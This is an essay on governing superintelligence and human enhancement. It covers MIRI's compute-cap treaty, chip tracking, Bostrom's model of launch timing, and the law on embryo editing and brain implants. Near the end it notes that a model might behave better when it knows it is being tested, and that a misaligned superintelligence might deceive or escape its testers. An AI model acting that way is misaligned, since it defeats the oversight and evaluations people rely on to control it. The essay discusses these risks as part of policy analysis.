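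The signatories didn't specify who would enforce the ban or who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. The first condition, scientific consensus, is especially demanding because nobody can test a method for controlling superintelligence on an actual superintelligence without building one. A strict judge might never lift the ban, while a lenient one might accept good results from weaker models. However, because the ban is conditional, people who want superintelligence eventually can still support it.

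### How a treaty would count computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a much more detailed proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would halt the development of more dangerous AI but let people keep using current, safe applications. MIRI's reason, given in its *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

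The draft limits computing power because chips are easier to count than ideas. Its thresholds are far below those in current law:

| Operations used in training | What would happen or already happens |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under the MIRI draft. |
| 10^24 | The MIRI draft bans anything larger. |
| 10^25 | The EU presumes systemic risk. |
| 10^26 | California's law applies. |

Countries would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic 40 percent of their top speed would take about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break it quickly.

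A secret cluster of about 320 H100s could reach MIRI's cap on training compute in three months. It would draw less than half a megawatt, no more than a few hundred homes use, so inspectors couldn't reliably find it by looking for unusual power consumption. Enforcing MIRI's cap therefore depends on keeping track of individual chips. Training a model at California's threshold in the same time would take about 32,000 chips and some 45 megawatts, which is much harder to hide, so a looser cap is easier to police.

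Tracking new chips is feasible because a handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines those factories need. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was still where its owner had declared it to be. Older chips are harder to track because they were sold before any register existed, and some were smuggled.

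Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The same chip can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that harmless and dangerous AI work are difficult to tell apart. Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run to check that the record matched the snapshots.

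Even perfect chip tracking would become less effective as training methods improved. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, after four years a training run at the cap would produce a model as good as one that takes about 80 times the cap to train today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would be the hardest part of their proposal to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research.

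Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons offer partial precedents, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from them. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and a single authority can enforce the rules. Advanced AI meets only the first condition, and better methods could eventually make such facilities unnecessary. Nuclear treaties restrict materials that few businesses need, whereas AI chips are already valuable across the economy.

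A country that refused to join a ban could make other countries' restraint ineffective. In 2002 Bostrom concluded that, in the case of dangerous nanotechnology, other countries might have to use force against such a country. Doing so would be extremely dangerous if it had nuclear weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offers similar provisions only as an illustration, with the expectation that governments would divide them among several treaties. MIRI's draft is good evidence that the technical part of a ban is possible with today's chips. The political part would require the United States and China to give up superintelligence even though each fears the other will build it.

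### What delay could cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, a year's delay would result in most of those 62 million deaths. Supporters of a ban can reply that a misaligned superintelligence would save nobody. They can also say that scientists would still have today's AI for medical research, so the only deaths to count against a ban are those that superintelligence would prevent and weaker AI would not.

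Bostrom also lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. If governments exempted their armed forces, the most advanced AI would move into military projects with less public oversight, and whoever controlled it might be able to stage a coup. People might also pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause later when it mattered.

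Hardware could accumulate during a pause in AI training. If governments stopped large training runs for three years but let new AI computing capacity keep doubling every nine months, developers would be adding capacity about 16 times as fast when the pause ended. They could then make a large jump in a few months, without the gradual experience that might have taught people to handle each step. A treaty could prevent much of this by also limiting chip production, but only if the limits applied from the start.

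Enforcement could also concentrate power. Bostrom worries that a worldwide control system might drift toward totalitarianism. Counting specialized chips requires little power over ordinary people, so this danger seems modest at first. It would grow as training methods improved, because inspectors would have to monitor smaller machines. In the worst case, people could build dangerous AI on home computers, and a government could enforce the ban only by watching everyone who owned a computer.

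A temporary ban might become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The officials in charge might be healthy and comfortable enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and so might their successors. This objection applies to the October 2025 statement, which has no deadline.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, to weigh deaths from waiting against deaths from a failed launch. A patient who waits might get a better surgeon, but might also die before the operation.

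His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. An immediate launch raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

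The main model adds time. Safety work reduces the risk each year, but people keep dying while they wait. The best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would save no more people than would die during that year:

> best wait in years = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p* × (*d* + *r*) / (*d* − *s*)]

*p* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, *d* is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and *s* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. A negative result means that launching immediately is best. The table gives the best wait for different starting risks and, where waiting is worthwhile, the risk that remains at launch.

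| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The waits are mostly short. The last column shows that if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best policy for people alive today is to launch while there is still almost a one-in-five chance that everyone will die. When safety work is very slow, an early launch is best at most starting risks because waiting reduces the risk so little.

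Bostrom then varies the assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, since they value the extra centuries less. People who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should launch sooner. People who would refuse a coin toss between dying and doubling their remaining years should be somewhat more cautious.

The elderly, the sick and the very poor gain most from an early launch of superintelligent AI, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor an even shorter wait. Someone who considers 70 years a full life would reach the opposite conclusion, but Bostrom rejects that view. He argues that people may value later years less only because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

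### Whose interests count

The model counts only people alive now, not those who would be born later if humanity survived. One critic of the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked extinction for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this standard as the whole of ethics, and that working out the implications of one part of a complicated view can still be useful. He had planned a separate analysis of the timing that would minimize existential risk, but set it aside.

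The choice of standard matters a great deal. Every row of the next table assumes an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, while the other assumptions vary. The discounting results are Bostrom's, and the last three rows are calculated from his formula with different numbers.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's main model | 8 months |
| The future counts for 3 percent less each year | 2.6 years |
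| The same discount, with life twice as good after success | none |
| Success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | 11 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction | 29 years |

The row on today's death rate reveals a weakness that doesn't depend on ethics. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths next year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to less than a third of that, because most people will die decades from now. The main model therefore exaggerates the cost of short delays. (The true best wait would be somewhat less than 11 years, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.)

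The last row uses an invented figure for other extinction risks, but almost any plausible figure would justify waiting much longer than eight months, though not forever. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks. Executives and politicians could therefore choose a launch date that is reasonable for themselves but reckless for humanity.

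The model also leaves out who decides whether to launch. A patient can consent to surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, whether or not they consent. A failed launch could also leave a small group with permanent control over everyone else instead of killing people quickly, and that outcome might look like a success if measured by life expectancy.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but he also sums it up as the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which readers will reasonably take as a recommendation to move quickly now and slow down later.

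### A pause at the last moment

The best time to pause depends on when safety work is most productive. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more once they can study the actual system they might launch. In one set of scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after the system exists, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 or 10 percent. The best pause once the system is ready usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of the scenarios, people do best by getting the system ready sooner than they otherwise would and then pausing before launching it.

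Testing makes a late pause more useful, because developers can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In a modeled scenario where a system arrives in five years, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. The tests in the model are crude, which partly explains the small improvement.

A late pause is safe only if the finished system is harmless while researchers study it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this assumption, because a misaligned superintelligence might escape or deceive its testers before anyone decided to launch it. AI companies also use their newest models for internal research before releasing them, so a dangerous system could be doing important work during the pause. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would instead stop development well before such a system is finished, for long enough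 to enhance alignment researchers.

Competition is the other obstacle to a pause. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new government powers and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause alone. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level as they approach dangerous AI, the two countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors would then only have to verify that the biggest data centers were idle, which is much easier than working out what busy ones are doing.

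## Ethical and legal limits on enhancing people

Most countries control human enhancement more tightly than AI. A surgeon needs official permission to put an experimental implant in someone's brain, and in many countries implanting a gene-edited embryo is a crime. An AI company can usually train a new model and use it in its own research without permission. The medical rules protect patients and future children reasonably well, but they do much less to address competition, inequality and power. Those issues matter most if enhancement ever produces people whose abilities are far beyond the present human range.

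### What a child can't agree to

Adults who volunteer for a drug or an implant can learn the risks, accept them and later stop, but children have no say in whether their parents select or edit them as embryos. This lack of consent doesn't by itself make genetic enhancement wrong, because children also don't consent to the genes they get by chance or to their parents' choice of school. Even Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard and one of the best-known critics of enhancement, doesn't rest his case on consent.

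It is more useful to ask whether the child will later have good reason to be glad of the parents' choice. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Allen Buchanan and three colleagues distinguished abilities that help with almost any plan of life from those that suit only the life the parents have in mind. Intelligence fits fairly easily into the first group, but the parents' expectations may still do harm. Ishii (2026) warns in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that parents who trust a genetic score may neglect the upbringing that the trait also needs, or impose so much that the child resents them.

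### Harm that takes decades to appear

From about 1940 to 1971, doctors gave millions of pregnant women DES, a synthetic estrogen, hoping to prevent miscarriages. Most of the babies seemed healthy. In 1971, doctors in Boston traced a rare vaginal cancer in young women to the DES their mothers had taken. A trial that followed the babies for ten years would probably have missed the cancer.

Selection for intelligence could have effects that take even longer to appear. Ishii cites a 2022 report of a causal link between higher IQ and Parkinson's disease, which usually begins at around 60. If a child conceived in 2027 developed the disease at that age, it would appear in the late 2080s. One report is weak evidence, and a small rise in IQ would probably change the risk very little. But a regulator who insisted on observing a whole enhanced life would have to wait longer than most careers last.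 The realistic alternative is to allow small changes first and permit larger ones only after the first children have reached an agreed age in good health.

Edited embryos are also hard to check before birth. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, and a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Newer tools make fewer mistakes. In one study of ordinary body cells, prime editing, which rewrites DNA without cutting fully through it, caused fewer than one unwanted insertion or deletion per 500 edits. At a rate of one in 500, a single correction would have a 0.2 percent chance of such an error, but 100 edits to raise intelligence would have an 18 percent chance of at least one. A good safety record in preventing disease therefore wouldn't show that enhancement was safe.

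### Changing one's mind

Most drugs wear off within a day or so, and surgeons can often take out an implant, but this reversibility protects patients only if they control it. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the company that made it ran out of money, she had to give it up against her wishes. A worker whose job depended on an enhancing implant would face the same risk of losing it if its maker ran out of money.

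Genetic choices are permanent, though embryo selection at least adds no variants that the parents don't already carry.

### Pressure from employers, parents and states

Consent means less when someone would lose their job by refusing. US Air Force pilots could choose whether to take amphetamine on long missions, but the consent form warned that a commander might find them unfit to fly if they declined. A civilian employer could put similar pressure on employees by promoting whoever worked longest.

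Parents may feel similar pressure. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects more reluctant users than eager ones. He gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and could change a future child's skin color. The parent might find the idea abhorrent but still feel obliged to do it.

How much competitive pressure matters depends on the trait. If every child grew five centimeters taller, no one would gain an advantage and all the parents would have paid for nothing. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2009 survey of cognitive enhancement that intelligence is different, because other people benefit from a clever person's discoveries. This is true of discoveries, but places at the best universities are limited, so competitive pressure would remain.

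Tsvi proposes a legal defense against state pressure in *The principle of genomic liberty*. He argues that parents have the right to choose their children's genomes freely, with some possible exceptions that governments could regulate. A commenter on a related essay, *Genomic emancipation*, feared that a dictatorship or a cult would use the technology to create easily indoctrinated children or soldiers without empathy. Tsvi's principle would not stop a dictatorship, which would ignore it, and a cult could invoke it, so preventing abuse by cults would depend largely on the exceptions.

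### Sandel, Agar and their critics

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Sandel objects mainly to the attitude behind enhancement. He argues that parents should accept their children as gifts, and that choosing a child's talents expresses a wish for mastery instead. His political argument is that successful people have a reason to share with the less fortunate because they know their own talents are partly luck. This solidarity would weaken if they came to see talent as something their families had achieved.

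Buchanan replies in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that people can appreciate what they have and still improve it. He points out that literacy and science were enhancements too. A controlling parent deserves criticism, but that is a weak reason to forbid a technology that other parents would use well. This reply answers Sandel's point about attitudes better than his point about solidarity, which concerns everyone. Darnovsky (2021) describes how solidarity could suffer even if genetic upgrades did nothing. Teachers and tutors would treat upgraded children as special, and people would credit the results of that treatment to the children's genes.

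In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg turned respect for nature into a practical test. They proposed asking why evolution hasn't already produced a given enhancement, which is the same question behind Algernon's law. The test is useful for judging medical risk but doesn't address Sandel's worry about parents.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects, in *Humanity's End* (2010), to radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond what any human can now do. He fears that radically enhanced people would lose the experiences and relationships that make a human life valuable, and that they would harm the rest of us. On this view, raising a child's expected IQ from 100 to 145 could be acceptable, but Tsvi's goal of many people at 7 standard deviations above average would almost certainly go too far.

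Agar has also argued that radically enhanced people might have a higher moral status than everyone else. Buchanan thinks moral status works like a threshold, so anyone who can reason about right and wrong has full rights, and greater ability doesn't raise their status further. Buchanan's view seems the better account of what enhanced people would owe to others, but enhanced people might not accept it.

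### The law on editing embryos

More than 70 countries prohibit heritable genome editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2023), an advocacy group that opposes the practice. The rules on selecting embryos for intelligence vary more. Few countries wrote these rules with polygenic scores in mind, and the last column follows Ishii's reading of them.

| Country | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Selecting embryos for intelligence |
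|---|---|---|
| United States | blocked, because regulators may not consider a trial | allowed |
| United Kingdom | illegal | illegal |
| Japan | up to 10 years in prison under a law passed in July 2026 | probably not permitted |
| China | up to 7 years in prison | probably not permitted |
| Germany | up to 5 years in prison | probably not permitted |

The American restriction is the most fragile, because it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. A clause in the annual spending bill bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves an edited embryo, and no company may run a trial without the FDA's permission. Congress has never made implanting an edited embryo a crime. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2027 spending bill contains the clause again. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and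 the full committee restored it two weeks later (Center for Genetics and Society, *What Rider?*).

Japan previously relied on guidelines with no penalties. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that Japan's new law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which iterated embryo selection would need. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must send the government their plans and wait 60 days before starting. The government can order changes or stop the work.

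In May 2025, three organizations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The announcement from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) cites poor evidence of safety, few patients who need the procedure and no ethical consensus. It also warns of an open or underground market in enhancement. The organizations repeated the call in November 2025, after reports of start-ups hoping to edit embryos.

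Few couples need heritable modification to avoid passing on a genetic disease, because most of those at risk can already choose an unaffected embryo. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would almost certainly pass on the disease to every embryo. This shortage of patients gives companies that need many customers a strong reason to favor enhancement. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of the company Nucleostream, described heritable modification as "only for enhancement" at a 2025 conference in Berkeley.

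The start-ups describe their aims differently:

- Preventive says it wants to prevent disease, and promises to publish its findings and hold off trials until editing is proven safe, according to Business Standard (2025). It has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.
- Bootstrap Bio makes intelligence part of its pitch and has considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.
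- Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics, which wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports. It plans to work only in the United States, where it can't start a pregnancy unless Congress changes the law.

Berry suggested that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The organizations behind the moratorium think it would take well over a decade to understand the risks. Both estimates could be right, because starting a pregnancy takes much less time than finding out whether the child will stay healthy.

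Patents are another barrier. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newer editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. That could stop a company that depends on the institute's patents, but probably not a clinic in a country where no one would enforce them.

### The law on choosing embryos

Most countries that regulate embryo testing permit it only for serious disease, which excludes selecting for intelligence. The United States has no such rule. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in January 2026 that clinics shouldn't use polygenic screening outside research, but its members are free to ignore the advice.

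The UK has the clearest prohibition, but it is hard to enforce. Peter Thompson, who heads the country's fertility regulator, writes in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that sending the analysis abroad doesn't get around the law, because a British clinic may not use the results to choose an embryo. But patients can send their embryos' data to an American company and then ask the clinic for a specific embryo by number. The London embryologist Cristina Hickman doubts that a judge would make them accept a different one, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*.

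### Rules for brain implants

In the United States, a company needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board before it tests a new brain implant in people. It usually starts with a few patients and moves to a larger trial if the early results are good. The FDA weighs the risk of surgery against the benefit to the patient, so an enhancement trial in healthy volunteers would be much harder to justify.

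Once the FDA approves a device or drug, American doctors may use it for purposes the agency never reviewed. Many healthy people already get modafinil this way. Surgeons could therefore put an implant approved for paralysis into healthy people without a trial in healthy people, although they would risk a lawsuit if they harmed someone. The European Union is stricter about brain stimulators that work from outside the skull. It applies its medical-device rules even to those sold with no medical purpose and puts them in its highest risk class.

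UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against nonmedical use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers not to use the technology to monitor productivity. It also calls for explicit consent. The recommendation is not legally binding, so its practical effect depends on national laws.

### Who should get strong enhancement?

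Access would matter little for weak enhancement and a great deal for strong enhancement. Suppose 1 percent of children gain an average of 7 IQ points from embryo selection. They would make up about 6 percent of all people above 160. If the same children gained 45 points, they would make up 98 percent. (Both figures assume that the enhanced children are as varied as everyone else.)

| Who gets it | Effect on inequality | Effect on power |
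|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can pay | Rich families pull ahead and pass the advantage on. | It gathers in one social class. |
| Everyone, at public expense | The gap among new children shrinks, but older people and poorer countries lose out. | It stays the most dispersed. |
| A small vetted group | Few people gain directly, but the law itself creates the inequality. | It gathers in the group and whoever selects it. |
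| Nobody in one country | Rich families go abroad. | It moves to countries that permit enhancement. |

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi argues for general access to enhancement methods. He doesn't think developers must share a new method immediately, but he thinks withholding it would "justifiably cause a lot of conflict." The same genetic methods can also prevent disease, which gives everyone a strong claim to them once the expensive early stage is over. He also warns that a country that feared its rival's enhanced children might rush to build advanced AI before they grew up.

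Gordon and Ragonese would instead give cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a team of altruistic researchers to work on AI alignment. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they accept that even well-meaning members of such a team could face conflicting incentives. Vetting might bring the benefits of enhancement with few dangerous recipients. But if IQ follows a bell curve even at the extremes, only about 2,300 people alive have an IQ of 175 or more. Enhancing a vetted team of 1,000 to that level would make the team nearly a third of all such people, and its members would all work for one institution.

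Limiting enhancement to trustworthy people makes most sense for adults, because a government that applied this limit to genetic enhancement would have to judge the parents instead of the embryos. Officials would then decide who may have exceptionally clever children, which is uncomfortably close to the eugenics programs of the last century. Tsvi is right to reject such a policy. General access is safer in this respect, but it removes any chance of keeping strong enhancement from people who would misuse it.

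Buchanan is fairly optimistic that useful enhancements would spread, as literacy and mobile phones did. He notes that some become more valuable when other people have them too, which would give governments an economic reason to subsidize them. Price is already a barrier, though. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, gives prices of $1,000 to $2,500 per embryo. At those prices, screening ten embryos would cost $10,000 to $25,000 on top of the fertility treatment. Making screening free wouldn't be enough to reach many families, because only 2.6 percent of American births in 2023 followed IVF. If all those children had gained 7 points, the average for that year's babies would have risen by less than 0.2 points.

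### What prior approval catches

Under prior approval, a maker has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it. This catches treatments that don't work and common side effects that appear quickly. It is much worse at finding rare side effects. If a complication never occurs among *n* patients, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at 3/*n*. After 30 patients, it could still affect one person in ten, and after 300, one in a hundred.

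Less human enhancement also needs prior approval than people tend to assume. American companies sell polygenic embryo scores without showing the FDA that the scores work, and doctors prescribe approved drugs to healthy people. The strictest controls apply to implants and edited embryos, which hardly anyone yet uses for enhancement.

Medical trials, however well designed, don't measure effects on people outside them. The FDA can consider whether an implant harms its user, but not whether the implant's success will force the user's colleagues to get one. Such effects appear only after many people have adopted a technology, which is also when the technology is hardest to restrict. Philosophers of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

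Competition between countries can also weaken the rules. Newberger and colleagues report that the House committee behind the 2027 spending bill wants the FDA to make early drug trials easier, because companies increasingly run them in China and Australia. Simpler paperwork may do no harm, but a country that loosened its rules on enhancement for the same reason would pressure others to follow.

### Could governments approve AI in the same way?

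Some parts of medical approval would transfer easily to AI. Japan requires embryo researchers to file a plan and then wait before starting, and governments could require the same of companies planning large training runs. Independent testers could examine the model, and the company could release it to a few users before everyone else. Companies would also have to report serious failures after release.

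The approval would have to come earlier than it does for most products. A drug has no effect until someone takes it, but a company can use an AI internally before releasing it, and a rule that applied only to public release would not cover that use.

Tests of AI are also less reliable than drug trials. An AI model, unlike a drug, might recognize that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Engineers may change a model or connect it to new tools after testing. Approval would work best for specific dangers that testers can provoke safely, such as help with making weapons. It couldn't show that a superintelligence would remain obedient once it was able to escape control.

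Another problem is that new drugs often take about a decade to get from the first human trial to approval, whereas a leading AI model can be out of date in months. Regulators would have to work far faster than they do in medicine, or their approval process would amount to a pause. Supporters of a ban might welcome that, but developers, like embryo-editing start-ups, would then have a reason to look for a more permissive country. Large data centers are harder to move than fertility clinics, so governments have somewhat more control over AI training than over embryo editing.

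The burden of proof may be the most useful part of drug regulation to copy for AI. When Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge could not show whether the risk was low or high, the company decided for itself what to do. A drug maker with equally unclear safety evidence would normally have to run another trial before selling the drug.
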